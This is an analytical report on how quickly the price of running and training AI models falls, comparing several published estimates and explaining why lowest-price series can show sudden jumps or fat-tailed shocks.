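# Sudden Declines in the Cost of AI Training and Inference: Forecasting and Fat Tails

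## What counts as a sudden fall in AI costs?

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, pay for computation at two stages. Training is the computation that produces a model, and the developer pays for it once per model. Inference is the computation that answers a user's request, and it costs money at every use. Both have become much cheaper for a given level of ability. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), a report for the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of running a model at a given level of performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023.

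A forecaster who expected a fall that steep has nothing to explain, however sudden it sounds. It is harder to say how large unexpected falls can be, how often they happen, and whether the cost histories of solar panels, batteries and other technologies can help estimate their odds. Answering these questions requires being clear about which cost is meant, because "the cost of AI" can mean several things, and one can fall while the others stay the same.

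### Prices, tokens and tasks

Cost is what the producer spends, and price is what the buyer pays. Outsiders mostly see list prices. Zhu (2026) built a price index from 21,024 of them in *The Price of Intelligence*, but warned that buyers may pay less than the list price through discounts for batch work or committed use, which the public record does not show. Zhu adds that list prices may also differ greatly from cost because of subsidised and strategic pricing. A seller can therefore halve its price overnight without any technical advance, or leave its price unchanged after an advance and keep the savings as profit.

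Sellers charge by the token, a piece of text about the size of a short word or part of a longer one. *PCF All The Way Down* (2026) lists OpenAI's rates for its GPT-6 Sol model as $2.00 per million input tokens (what the model reads), $10.00 per million output tokens (what it writes) and $0.20 per million cached input tokens (text the provider has stored from an earlier request). Analysts often average the input and output prices, weighting input three to one, which gives GPT-6 Sol a single price of $4.00 per million tokens.

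The blend is a convention, and the mix of tokens in real work can be quite different. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) broke down the spending of a coding agent, a model that works through a programming job in many steps, at the list prices of the model Kimi K3. With reasoning effort set to low, output made up 3.6% of the tokens and 53.6% of the bill, while cached input made up 90% of the tokens and 27% of the bill. Halving the output price would cut that agent's bill by about 27%, compared with about 13% for halving the cached input price.

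Price per token also ignores capability, since it counts a token from a weak model the same as one from a strong model. A second measure, price at fixed capability, is the lowest price at which any model reaches a stated score on a benchmark, a standard test for models. In a study of language-model prices, Epoch AI went through models in order of release, kept each one that reached the score at a lower price than all before it, and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of those prices. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, the original GPT-4 scored 33% at a blended $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023. The cheapest model to match it cost $15.00 in November 2023, $6.00 on 26 February 2024, $0.50 on 4 March 2024, $0.13 that May and $0.12 in December. Epoch AI summarises this as a fortyfold fall per year, but the price fell in uneven steps, including a twelvefold drop within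 one week.

That step is somewhat doubtful. The model that caused it, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, scored exactly 33%, and Epoch AI reports a standard error of about three percentage points for its own scores on this test. If Haiku had scored one point lower, the price would have stayed at $6.00 until mid-April, when models at $1.20 and then $0.89 reached the required score. The total fall by May would have been the same, but in smaller steps.

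Steps do appear under other methods. Zhu estimated each model's capability from many benchmarks and calculated how prices changed at constant capability between January 2025 and July 2026. Half of the decline came in two months, February and September 2025. New models drove the decline, while the prices of models already on sale hardly changed. As a result, an index that tracks each model's own price fell only 7% a year, compared with about 40% for Zhu's main index.

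Price per task is what it costs to complete a piece of work, including every token the model uses on it. The usual calculation, as in *WorkFactory* (2026), multiplies the number of tokens of each kind by their price, averages over the repeated runs of each task, and then averages over tasks. The tokens that a "reasoning" model writes to itself before it answers count as output. Epoch AI left reasoning models out of its study because they can use so many of these tokens that their price per token makes them look cheaper than they are. Agents use further tokens because they feed the same material back into the model at every step. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that agents' token use varies widely between problems and even between runs, and that longer runs did not succeed more often. As a result, price per task varies widely. In *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), which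 tested agents on data analysis at list prices of 6 October 2026, one task cost $0.055 on average with a GLM model and $8.46 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

A fourth measure, dollars per unit of computation, is the price of raw arithmetic on a chip, whatever model runs on it. It falls much more slowly. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) uses an estimate of about 30% a year.

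### Two cost identities

These measures fit together through two identities, equations that hold by definition. The one for training is short:

Training cost = dollars per operation × operations needed to reach the capability

An operation is one elementary arithmetic step, such as a multiplication. Dollars per operation depends on the price of chips and electricity and on how fully the developer uses the chips. The number of operations needed depends on algorithmic efficiency, which rises as developers find better methods and better data. The identity covers only computation and excludes salaries and abandoned experiments. In a conversation about AI in 2040 published by Epoch AI, a speaker cites the two factors as a reason for developers to wait, since training runs that start later go faster thanks to better algorithms and more computing power.

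The identity for inference has more parts:

Price per task = (dollars per chip-hour ÷ operations delivered per chip-hour) × operations per token × tokens per task × markup

Dollars per chip-hour is the cost of having one chip for one hour, including purchase or rent, power and housing. Operations delivered per chip-hour is the amount of arithmetic the chip actually performs in that hour, which is less than the maker's rated maximum. Faster chips raise it, and so does software that wastes less of the chip's time. Dividing the first by the second gives dollars per operation, so cheaper hardware lowers the cost of both training and inference.

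Operations per token depends mainly on the model's number of parameters, the adjustable numbers set during training. Gundlach and colleagues use the rule of thumb that inference computation is proportional to the number of parameters, and training computation to the square of that number. By that rule, halving the parameters needed for a given capability halves the operations per token and cuts the operations for training to a quarter. Tokens per task depends on how long the work is and how verbose the model is. It tends to grow as models take on harder tasks, which often need more steps, according to an Epoch AI essay on the burden of inference costs. Markup is the ratio of the seller's price to the cost of the computation, so it is below one when the seller charges less than that cost.

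Some invented numbers illustrate the identity. Suppose a chip-hour costs $2 and delivers 10^18 operations, a token takes 2 × 10^11 operations, a task takes 50,000 tokens, and the seller charges twice its cost. One token then costs the seller $0.0000004, or $0.40 per million, and one task costs it 2 cents. The buyer pays 4 cents. Unlike real price lists, the example treats all tokens alike, but the argument does not depend on this simplification.

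Because the factors multiply, changes in cost are easier to analyse in logarithms. A log change is the natural logarithm of the ratio of new cost to old. It is −0.105 for a cut of 10%, −0.69 for a halving and −2.3 for a tenfold fall, whatever the starting level. The log change in price per task is the sum of the log changes in the factors, except that the change in operations per chip-hour is subtracted. If the other factors stay fixed, a shock to one passes through in full, so a new method that halves the operations per token also halves the price per task.

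But other factors often do change. In the example above, a model that needs half the operations per token but writes three times as many tokens raises the price of a task from 4 cents to 6 (−0.69 + 1.10 = +0.41). Gundlach and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which inference becomes ten times cheaper but the next small gain in performance takes a hundred times as much inference, so the best available result costs ten times as much as before. In their data, the price of a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year while the cost of running the best model of the day rose. An accurate headline about one of these trends can therefore mislead a reader who cares about the other.

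### Measuring "sudden" against the trend

Solar modules have fallen in cost by about 10% a year on average since 1980, according to Farmer and Lafond (2015) in *How predictable is technological progress?* At that pace, a 90% cut takes about 22 years. Lithium batteries fell in cost about a hundredfold between 1991 and 2024, according to figures in Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing*. That is about 13% a year, so the same cut takes about 16 years. It takes one year if prices fall tenfold a year, and eleven months at Roodman's thirteenfold rate. A 90% cut over twelve months would therefore be extraordinary for solar modules but slightly slower than Roodman's rate for AI.

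So the size of a fall cannot by itself make it a surprise. Farmer and Lafond's model separates the expected part from the rest. Write y(t) for the logarithm of cost in year t. Then

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

where μ is the drift, the average log change per year (negative when costs fall), and n(t) is the cost shock, the part of the year's change that the model did not expect. The volatility K is the standard deviation of those shocks. In this model shocks accumulate: next year's forecast starts from wherever the cost ended up this year. The alternative is a fixed trend line to which costs return, so that a lucky year buys nothing lasting.

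A jump is a single large shock rather than many small ones that add up. Whether a fall looks like a jump depends on how often the price is recorded. The twelvefold fall in March 2024 is a log change of −2.5, which is enormous for one week but does not stand out in yearly data, where the trend is −3.7 a year.

A structural break is a lasting change in the drift or the volatility. If a technology has a drift of −0.1 a year, a one-off jump of −1.0 and a break that doubles the drift to −0.2 lead to the same cost after ten years. The jump is obvious when it happens, but the break adds only −0.1 to the first year's change. Ordinary noise can easily hide a change that small, so a forecaster may need years to recognise the break.

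A fat tail is a property of the distribution of shocks. Shocks of five or six standard deviations almost never happen under a normal distribution (the bell curve), but they occasionally happen under a fat-tailed distribution with the same standard deviation. The table compares three hypothetical technologies over one year. Shocks to the fat-tailed one follow Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a common textbook choice, scaled to the stated volatility. "Forecast" means the cost that the drift implies.

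| Technology | Cost falls at least tenfold | Cost ends at a third of the forecast or less | Cost ends at a hundredth of the forecast or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steep trend (drift −2.3, volatility 0.2, normal shocks) | 1 in 2 | 1 in 50 million | practically never |
| Noisy trend (drift −0.105, volatility 0.8, normal shocks) | 1 in 330 | 1 in 12 | 1 in 230 million |
| Fat tail (drift −0.105, volatility 0.2, Student's t shocks) | 1 in 6,300 | 1 in 810 | 1 in 58,000 |

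The steep technology produces tenfold cost falls half the time, but they are almost never a surprise. The noisy technology produces frequent surprises of limited size. A threefold surprise is much more likely to come from the noisy technology than from the fat-tailed one, and only the very largest surprises are more likely to come from the fat-tailed one. In most years, the fat-tailed technology has only small shocks. Its shock is within 0.1 of zero 55% of the time, compared with 38% for normal shocks of the same volatility, so a short record may show no sign of the fat tail.

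How much of a price fall counts as a shock also depends on the forecasting model and what the forecaster already knew. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that a score of 75% on GPQA Diamond cost $0.30 per question with OpenAI's o3 in early 2025 and $0.0004 with GPT-5.6 Luna just under 18 months later, a 725-fold fall. A forecaster who relied on the average decline of thirteenfold a year would have expected about a 47-fold fall and would have to count the remaining factor of 15 as a shock. But they also find that prices fall fastest when a performance level is new, initially at 75-fold a year. A forecaster who projected that rate over the whole 18 months would have expected about a 650-fold fall and seen almost no shock. Because the early rate slows with time, a fair estimate of the shock lies somewhere between these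 two.

The trend is enough for many purposes, but not for deciding whether to borrow money to build a data centre, since the price of computation might collapse before the money is earned back. It is also not enough to forecast how widely a capability will spread. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, points out that automation requires AI labour to be affordable as well as possible. One unexpected tenfold fall in cost could make a capability affordable to many more users years before the trend would have.

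## How fast does the price of running AI models fall?

Estimates of the yearly fall in the price of running AI models range from 7% to 900-fold. Some track the cheapest model that reaches a given score, while others track the full bill for running a benchmark or the average list price across hundreds of models. The estimates also rest on short records, so one or two releases can change the measured rate severalfold.

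### The cheapest model at a given score

Epoch AI estimated that the price of matching GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond fell fortyfold a year. It applied the same method to 21 score levels across six benchmarks, using models released between November 2021 and February 2025. The fitted trends show prices falling between ninefold and 900-fold a year, with a median of about fiftyfold.

The 900-fold rate is the yearly fall in the price of matching GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond, and it is based on only four models. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, cost $7.50 per million tokens, Claude 3.5 Sonnet $6.00 in June, Gemini 1.5 Pro $2.19 in September and Phi 4 $0.12 in December. The price fell about 62-fold in those seven months, and the yearly figure assumes five more months at a similar pace. The ninefold rates are for scores that GPT-3.5 Turbo reached in 2023, and each is based on about a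 year and a half of prices. Epoch AI warned that the fastest falls came in the most recent year and might not last.

The starting date affects the measured rate of decline for older capabilities too. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* cites a figure from Stanford University's 2025 AI Index that the price of GPT-3.5-level performance fell from $20 to $0.07 per million tokens between November 2022 and October 2024, or about 21-fold a year. Epoch AI's table contains the same two prices and several in between, and it shows that GPT-3.5 Turbo offered that performance for $2.00 by March 2023. Measured from March, three months later, the price fell about eightfold a year.

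Roodman's thirteenfold average comes from a newer study with Luke Emberson, which Epoch AI released in September 2026. They measured the cost of answering one question instead of the price per token, so the number of tokens used also counted, and they always took the cheapest way to reach a given score. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, a Portuguese account of the study, lists its five benchmarks: GPQA Diamond, the mathematics tests OTIS Mock AIME and FrontierMath, Chess Puzzles and Mystery Game Puzzles. Costs fell by an average of 47% a quarter, which compounds to thirteenfold a year. They fell by 39% to 43% a quarter on the game puzzles (roughly seven- to tenfold a year) and by 50% to 52% a quarter on the mathematics tests (roughly 16- to 19-fold a year).

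For newly reached scores, the price initially falls 75-fold a year, or 66% a quarter, averaged over the five benchmarks. Two years later, it falls by only 32% a quarter, or less than fivefold a year. Emberson and Roodman suggest that the first company to offer a new capability can charge a premium until rivals catch up, though Pplware notes that they did not test this explanation. If they are right, part of the early fall is a shrinking markup. The cost of producing the answers may then have fallen more slowly than the price, as Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* also points out.

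This pattern is another reason to doubt that the 900-fold rate could last. Epoch AI's price record for GPT-4o's score ended only seven months after a model first reached that score, so the fitted line covers the period when prices usually fall fastest. Any average rate of decline across score levels will also be higher if models reached most of those levels recently.

### The bill for a whole benchmark

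Gundlach and colleagues also counted tokens, but they used many more models and a regression. For each model they multiplied the tokens it used on a benchmark by the lowest prices that any provider charged, with price data from April 2024 to November 2025. For GPQA Diamond this gave 138 prices for 93 models. They then fitted

log(cost of the run) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time

The logit of a score s is ln(s/(1−s)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The coefficient β₂ is the yearly change in log cost at a constant score. The main version excludes every model that was both worse and more expensive than an earlier one.

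Costs fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond (90% interval 2.4 to 11.5) and 11.7-fold on the AIME mathematics test (5.3 to 25.9). The estimate for SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, is 4.7-fold, but it comes from 13 data points and its interval includes the possibility that costs did not fall. Including every model lowers the three estimates to 3.8-fold, 7.0-fold and 1.6-fold. Costs fell faster at higher levels of performance, as in Emberson and Roodman's data. Within GPQA Diamond, they fell 31-fold a year in the highest band of scores and 1.7-fold in the lowest.

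Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons why their rates are lower than those in the 2025 Epoch AI study. They counted the extra tokens that newer models use, left out the first year after GPT-4, and had nearly ten times as many models per benchmark. Counting tokens cannot be the whole explanation, because Emberson and Roodman counted them too and still found a faster average fall. Unlike Gundlach and colleagues, Emberson and Roodman let the buyer choose the cheapest reasoning setting and token budget for each score, so better use of tokens shows up in their series as a lower price.

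The estimated rate of decline depends on the test, even within a single method. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) tracks the lowest cost per unit of output. Gundlach and colleagues quote its yearly rates of decline as 24.5-fold on MATH-500 and 3.2-fold on AIME 2024, both mathematics tests.

To separate technical progress from competition, Gundlach and colleagues repeated the analysis with only open-weight models. Anyone can download and host these models, so sellers have little room for a markup. Costs fell 4.6-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 4.7-fold on AIME. After removing the fall in hardware prices, they attributed about threefold a year to algorithmic efficiency. To estimate the effect of competition, they divided the rate for closed-weight models, which only their developers control, by the rate for open-weight ones. The result was smaller than their estimate for algorithmic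 efficiency, and it is uncertain because the intervals for the full sample and the open-weight models overlap widely.

In the same data, the cost of always using the best available model rose between threefold and 18-fold a year. That range is rough because only five to seven models per benchmark held the record, but the increase is consistent with the other evidence. On GPQA Diamond, record scores rose 48% faster than scores adjusted for cost.

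### Average list prices

All these studies look for cheap ways to reach a given score. Zhu instead built a price average like one a statistical office might publish, covering January 2025 to July 2026, and compared two ways of calculating it.

A matched-model index tracks each model's price over time. The simplest version takes every listing on sale in two consecutive months, divides its new price by its old one, and averages the ratios. A new model has no old price, so it enters the comparison only in its second month. Suppose that model A sells for $4.00 all year and that in June a better model B appears, also at $4.00. Every ratio is 1 and the index stays flat, although buyers now get more for their money. The market works much like this, because sellers price new models close to the ones they surpass. Zhu's matched-model index fell only 7% a year, a log change of −0.07.

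A hedonic index first estimates what buyers pay for quality. Zhu fitted the equation

log p = α + βθ + δ(t) + ε

where p is a model's list price, θ is its capability, and β is the price gradient, meaning how much more sellers charge for a more capable model. The month effect δ(t) gives the price level in month t for a model of fixed capability, and the changes in it make up the index. Because the gradient fell over the period, Zhu fitted the equation to 13 months at a time and linked the most recent monthly change from each fit.

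In the example, suppose β is 0.56, the median in Zhu's main estimates, so that one extra standard deviation of capability adds 75% to the price. Suppose also that B is one standard deviation more capable than A. When B arrives, the average capability on sale rises by half a standard deviation while the average price stays at $4.00. The index changes by −0.28, a fall of 24%.

The log of the actual index fell by 0.51 a year (95% interval 0.11 to 0.89), which is the fall of about 40% given in the introduction. The average list price rose slightly over the same months, so the entire fall came from better models at similar prices.

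This makes the result only as good as the measure of capability. Zhu estimated θ from 4,605 scores on 64 benchmarks, using the model

logit(score) = a(θ − d) + error

where d is a benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. Ten benchmarks with scores for both older and newer models serve as anchors, which hold the scale together over time.

The estimates of θ contain errors, especially for models with few scores, and Zhu tried three ways of handling them. The main one draws 20 plausible values for each model and averages the results. The draws ignore prices, so they add scatter unrelated to price, which flattens the price gradient and makes the fall look smaller. Treating the estimates as exact gives −0.89 a year. The remaining method, regression calibration, pulls each estimate θ̂ towards μ, the average capability of the models that appeared in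 the same month:

adjusted θ = μ + λ(θ̂ − μ), with λ = τ² / (τ² + s²)

Here τ² is the variance of true capability around μ and s is the model's standard error, so the least reliable scores move the most. This method gives −0.75 a year. Zhu does not claim to know which of the three is right.

The choice of anchors matters just as much. Six of the nine anchors that Zhu could test work differently for models from different years, as they might if test questions had leaked into training data. Removing the six hardly changes the ranking of models (the correlation between the two rankings is 0.998), but it shrinks the three rates to −0.34, −0.35 and −0.38. The rates change because the index also depends on the distances between models, and without the six anchors the same distance corresponds to a smaller difference in price. Across all six combinations, quality-adjusted prices fell by 29% to 59%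 a year, though two of the six intervals include zero.

Zhu had less success measuring the price per completed task. The three estimates of the yearly change in the log price are a rise of 0.31 from April 2025, a rise of 0.79 from September 2025, and a fall of 0.48 from March 2026, and all three intervals include zero. The main problem is that Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models, counted each model's tokens only once, in July or August 2026, so Zhu had to use the same counts for every earlier month. Zhu has withdrawn the per-task result reported in the first version of the paper. The per-task data also cover only 14 of the 87 models that were ever the cheapest at some score in Emberson and Roodman's study, so they cannot confirm or refute the thirteenfold fall.

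### Why the rates differ so much

The table puts the series on one scale.

| Series | What it measures | Period | Log change per year | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Lowest price per token at a given score | Nov 2021 to Feb 2025 | −2.2 to −6.8 | 9- to 900-fold |
| Emberson and Roodman | Lowest cost per question at a given score | 2023 to 2026 | −2.6 | 13-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of a benchmark run at a given score | Apr 2024 to Nov 2025 | −1.6 to −2.3 | 5- to 10-fold |
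| Zhu, hedonic | Average list price per token at a given capability | Jan 2025 to Jul 2026 | −0.34 to −0.89 | 29% to 59% |
| Zhu, matched-model | List price per token of models already on sale | Jan 2025 to Jul 2026 | −0.07 | 7% |

Zhu's hedonic index weights every model on sale equally, including those hardly anyone uses, while the fixed-score studies follow the cheapest model that reaches a given score. But averaging is not the only reason for the gap. Zhu also tracked the lowest price per token among models above a fixed capability, which is close to what the 2025 Epoch AI study did. That price fell by 37% a year for models above the median capability of January 2025 and by 57% for those above the 75th percentile, both well below the 92% drop that a thirteenfold fall represents.

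The age of these capabilities probably explains part of what remains. About 14 models already exceeded the median level in January 2025, and about seven exceeded the higher one, so the steep early fall in price may have been over by then. The position of the higher level is also uncertain. Across draws of plausible values, the yearly log change in price there ranges from −0.22 to −1.45 (more than a fourfold fall).

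The choice of models can affect the measured price decline more than the choice of method. Zhu had 2025 usage records for 56 models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models. A hedonic index of these models fell sevenfold over a year, or about 21-fold when weighted by the tokens each model processed. The sample is small and comes from one marketplace, but these hedonic declines are in the same range as those in the fixed-score studies. The matched-model index for the same 56 models rose.

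How much a buyer saves therefore depends on how it chooses models. A company that moves to the cheapest adequate model every few weeks might cut its costs at close to Emberson and Roodman's rate. A company that keeps using the same model will save almost nothing, and one that always uses the best model available will probably see its costs rise.

### How a lowest-price series creates jumps

Price at fixed capability is a running minimum, the lowest price so far among models that reach a given score. It stays flat until a cheaper model appears, then falls all at once. The price can therefore drop suddenly even when the technology improves gradually.

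Suppose the cost of providing some capability falls smoothly by a factor of ten a year. Developers release a new model every six months and price it at their cost at the time. The recorded price then stays flat between releases and falls by a factor of √10, or about 3.2, at each release, which is a change of −1.15 in its natural log.

The table shows how unusual these steps look at different recording intervals. It uses kurtosis, a common measure of how fat a distribution's tails are. Kurtosis is 3 for a normal distribution and higher when extreme values are more common.

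| Price recorded | Share of intervals with a fall | Distance of each fall from the average change | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | all, and all equal | none | not defined |
| Monthly | 1 in 6 | 2.2 standard deviations | 4.2 |
| Weekly | 1 in 26 | 5.0 standard deviations | 24 |
| Daily | 1 in 183 | 13.5 standard deviations | 180 |

Under a normal distribution, a weekly fall of five standard deviations would happen about once in 3.5 million weeks. Here it happens twice a year, so a statistician with only the weekly prices would find a very fat tail, even though the yearly price falls for the same technology do not vary. An estimate of tail thickness from data like these depends as much on the release schedule and the sampling interval as on the risk of a real surprise.

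Yearly data only partly solve the problem. If one release slips from December to January, the first year has one price fall and the next has three. The recorded falls are about 3.2-fold and 32-fold, although progress was equally fast in both years. Farmer and Lafond's model would treat the slow year as a lasting setback and forecast from the higher price, even though the next year makes up for it. Most of the series also begin in 2023, so there are only three or four yearly observations.

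Price gaps between product tiers can make the steps larger still. In Epoch AI's data, Gemini 1.5 Flash cost $0.13 per million tokens in May 2024 and scored 39% on GPQA Diamond. Phi 4 cost $0.12 that December and scored 53%, enough to match GPT-4o. The lowest price for GPT-4o's score fell 18-fold in one day, from $2.19 to $0.12. Cheap models had cost about that much since May, but none had matched GPT-4o's score before. The size of the step mostly reflects the price difference between large and small models.

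Costs fell steadily on some tests, while on others they barely moved for a long time and then dropped sharply, according to TGRT Haber's *Tarihin en hızlı ucuzlayan teknolojisi yapay zeka oldu*, a Turkish report on Emberson and Roodman's study. A forecaster cannot tell from the price record alone whether the second pattern arose because technical progress was uneven or because no cheaper model released in that period happened to reach the score.

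A running minimum also cannot rise, so if the cheapest seller withdraws a model or raises its price, the old low price stays in the record. Gundlach and colleagues found some price increases, generally where cheap platforms had stopped supporting older models, and removed them as unrepresentative. That makes sense for measuring technical progress, but someone who uses such data to estimate surprises will find only price falls and delays, even though buyers sometimes face higher prices.

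### Prices since August 2026

Newer figures show what buyers actually pay. Fortune (2026) reports data from Ramp, a corporate spending platform, in which American businesses paid $1.15 per million tokens at the peak in March 2026 and $0.68 by early September, a fall of 41%. Lena Park reported for the news site Forkast that the Silicon Data LLM Token Expenditure Index stood at $0.97 on 1 September, below a dollar for the first time and less than half its summer peak. The two series peaked at different times, which suggests they cover different buyers or different mixes of models.

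Ramp's average price can fall when customers switch to cheaper models, even if no seller cuts a price. Over the last month of the data, the share of usage going to the most advanced models dropped from about 53% to 45%. At hypothetical prices of $2.00 per million tokens for those models and $0.20 for all others, that shift alone would lower the average by 12%. The 41% fall is a poor measure of how much the price of a fixed capability fell.

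The most recent evidence is mixed. The thirteenfold rate is an average over about three years, and Pplware reports that Emberson and Roodman caution against treating their numbers as exact. All of the fall in Zhu's main index happened in 2025. From January to July 2026, its monthly changes add up to +0.05, with a 95% interval from −0.19 to +0.28, so a fall of up to about 28% a year is still possible. The first version of Zhu's paper included August and reported a much faster overall fall, of 0.73 a year in logs. But the August prices came from a different source, and the median change among the 203 models priced in both months was zero, so Zhu now ends the series in July.

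Within weeks of that end date, three leading developers cut prices in a 72-hour period, according to Park. The flat months may have been a pause between two drops, or the start of a slower trend. Zhu warns against using the measured rate to forecast later months. Moving the starting point from January to February 2025 changes the rate from −0.51 to −0.43 a year.

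## How fast does the cost of training fall?

The cost of the largest training runs has risen for years, while the cost of training a model to any fixed level of ability has fallen. The largest runs have become more expensive because leading developers have increased the amount of computation much faster than its price has dropped. *AI accelerating AI progress*, a set of slides from a talk at Anthropic, estimates that computation for the largest runs grew about fourfold a year over a decade. Cheaper hardware contributed a factor of about 1.3 a year, and higher spending contributed a factor of about three.

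Those figures are a few years old, but *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar estimate of 4.1-fold annual growth in training computation for notable models. Computation per dollar has recently grown by about 49% a year, so a run with 4.1 times as much computation would cost about 2.8 times as much. Training costs may have grown more slowly recently, since Anson Ho notes in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training computation.

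The clearest dollar figures for a fixed capability are for GPT-2, a 2019 language model. Willison (2026) quotes a comparison by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. OpenAI's original training run used 32 chips for a week and cost about $43,000. In January 2026, Karpathy trained a model that scored higher on the same 22 tests in three hours on eight Nvidia H100 chips, for about $73. The cost fell 600-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year (a log change of −0.9).

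Karpathy had already matched GPT-2 in 2024 for $672, according to Hans Gundlach's *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*. So the cost fell about 2.3-fold a year until 2024 and then ninefold in at most two years. The comparison is rough because Karpathy used a different test in 2024. The most likely reason for the faster fall is that people started trying to lower the cost. A public contest to train a small model of this kind as fast as possible began in 2024, and Karpathy's later program used many of the improvements from it.

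Of the fall in training costs up to 2024, Gundlach attributes a factor of about ten to cheaper hardware, about three to fewer operations, and the remaining factor of roughly two to software that kept the chips busier. Some of the inputs could be wrong by a factor of four, so the software factor might be negligible or quite large.

### Hardware: steady over a decade, uneven over a year

Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* divides the combined peak performance of the AI chips sold each quarter by the inflation-adjusted dollars buyers spent on them. Performance per dollar grew by 49% a year from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025 (90% interval 36% to 66%). The cost per operation therefore fell by 33% a year (a log change of −0.40), close to the 30% that *The Price of Progress* uses.

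Peak performance per dollar grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then about 100% a year as buyers moved to Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation of chips. In the last quarter of 2024, a dollar spent on the GB200, the first Blackwell chip in the data, bought 1.9 times as much peak performance as a dollar spent on an H100. For a company that switched at once, this was a step of −0.65 in the natural log of cost. The market average changed more slowly because buyers switched gradually, with Blackwell's share of spending rising from 20% in that quarter to 79% a year later.

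Over longer periods the trend looks steadier. Epoch AI finds the GB300, a later Blackwell chip, about 37 times as cost-effective as Nvidia's P100 was at its launch in 2016, which is again a gain of about 49% a year. These figures use the makers' rated maximum performance, so real training runs may gain more or less.

The cost of training could also fall suddenly without better chips, if chip sellers cut their profit margins. By Epoch AI's figures, Google's TPU v6e chip has almost six times the performance per dollar of Nvidia's H100. But Epoch AI prices Google's chips at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, and Nvidia's at what customers pay Nvidia. Part of the gap is therefore Nvidia's profit, which a price war could reduce.

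### Why estimates of algorithmic progress differ

Researchers express algorithmic progress as a compute-equivalent gain. If an old method needs 3 × 10^20 operations to reach a result and a new method needs 10^20 to reach the same result, the new method's gain is 3.

The best-known estimate, from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), is that the computation needed to reach a given error in predicting text halved every eight months from 2012 to 2023. That is a 2.8-fold fall per year, which most people round to threefold. Ho and colleagues fitted a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's error from its number of parameters and the amount of text it trained on, to more than 200 results on two text-prediction tests. In their equation, the effective values of both quantities grow exponentially with time, so a newer model is treated as having more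 parameters and more training text than it does. The conference version of the paper gives a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months for the halving time, or a fall of 64-fold to 1.5-fold per year.

The fit assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any one time. In his Epoch AI essay, Ho calls this assumption clearly false. If the developers with the largest budgets also have the best methods, the fit cannot cleanly separate the effects of budget and methods. Ho cites Parker Whitfill's critique that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower.

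*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines many benchmarks to place every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty on one scale, which allows comparisons between models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Ho's essay reports the paper's main estimate as sixfold a year, with a range of 2-fold to 50-fold across model families. Two other analyses of the data gave 10-fold and 20-fold.

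The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI. The study takes models from 2023 to 2025 and keeps those that reached a given score with less training computation than any earlier model. It then fits a line through them and repeats this for many scores. The median rate is 16-fold a year, and an average with subjective weights gives 60-fold. "Catch-up" progress is the fall in the training computation needed to match an existing capability. Rohin Shah, a co-author of the Rosetta Stone paper, agrees that threefold is too low for this kind of progress.

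A trend line fitted to record-setting models has the same weakness as the lowest-price series for inference, since two releases close together can produce absurd rates. Ho's example is GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training computation. If that drop repeated every month for a year, training computation would fall by a factor of 244 million. MIRI forecasts a 20-fold fall for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

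Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, chose a public training recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained small models with combinations of the two. They measured the results with ten fairly easy tests. At a budget of 10^19 operations, the computation needed for the same performance fell by a factor of 1.57 a year.

| Estimate | Evidence | Fall in computation per year | Log change per year |
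|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Experiments on small models, 2019 to 2025 | 1.57-fold | −0.45 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Experiments extrapolated to the budgets of 2023 | 2.1-fold | −0.74 |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Text-prediction results, 2012 to 2023 | 3-fold | −1.0 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Many benchmarks on one scale | 6-fold | −1.8 |
| MIRI | Least computation so far at each score, 2023 to 2025 | 16- to 60-fold | −2.8 to −4.1 |

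Much of the spread comes from what each estimate includes. The 2024 study covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. MIRI's estimate includes post-training as well, and Ho's essay cites an estimate that early reasoning models improved on some tests by as much as they would have with about ten times the computation. MIRI's estimate also covers only a period when such methods were spreading.

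Distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a larger "teacher" model, can also exaggerate the gain. DistilBERT, an early case that Ho describes, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities for 3% of the training computation. Someone who already has the teacher does save that much, but the figure leaves out the computation used to train the teacher.

Agreement between estimates can also mislead. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) groups three well-known figures of three- to fourfold a year: the 2024 pre-training estimate, a guess by Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei, and the estimate from inference prices in *The Price of Progress*. These figures measure different things, so their agreement is little evidence that any of them is right.

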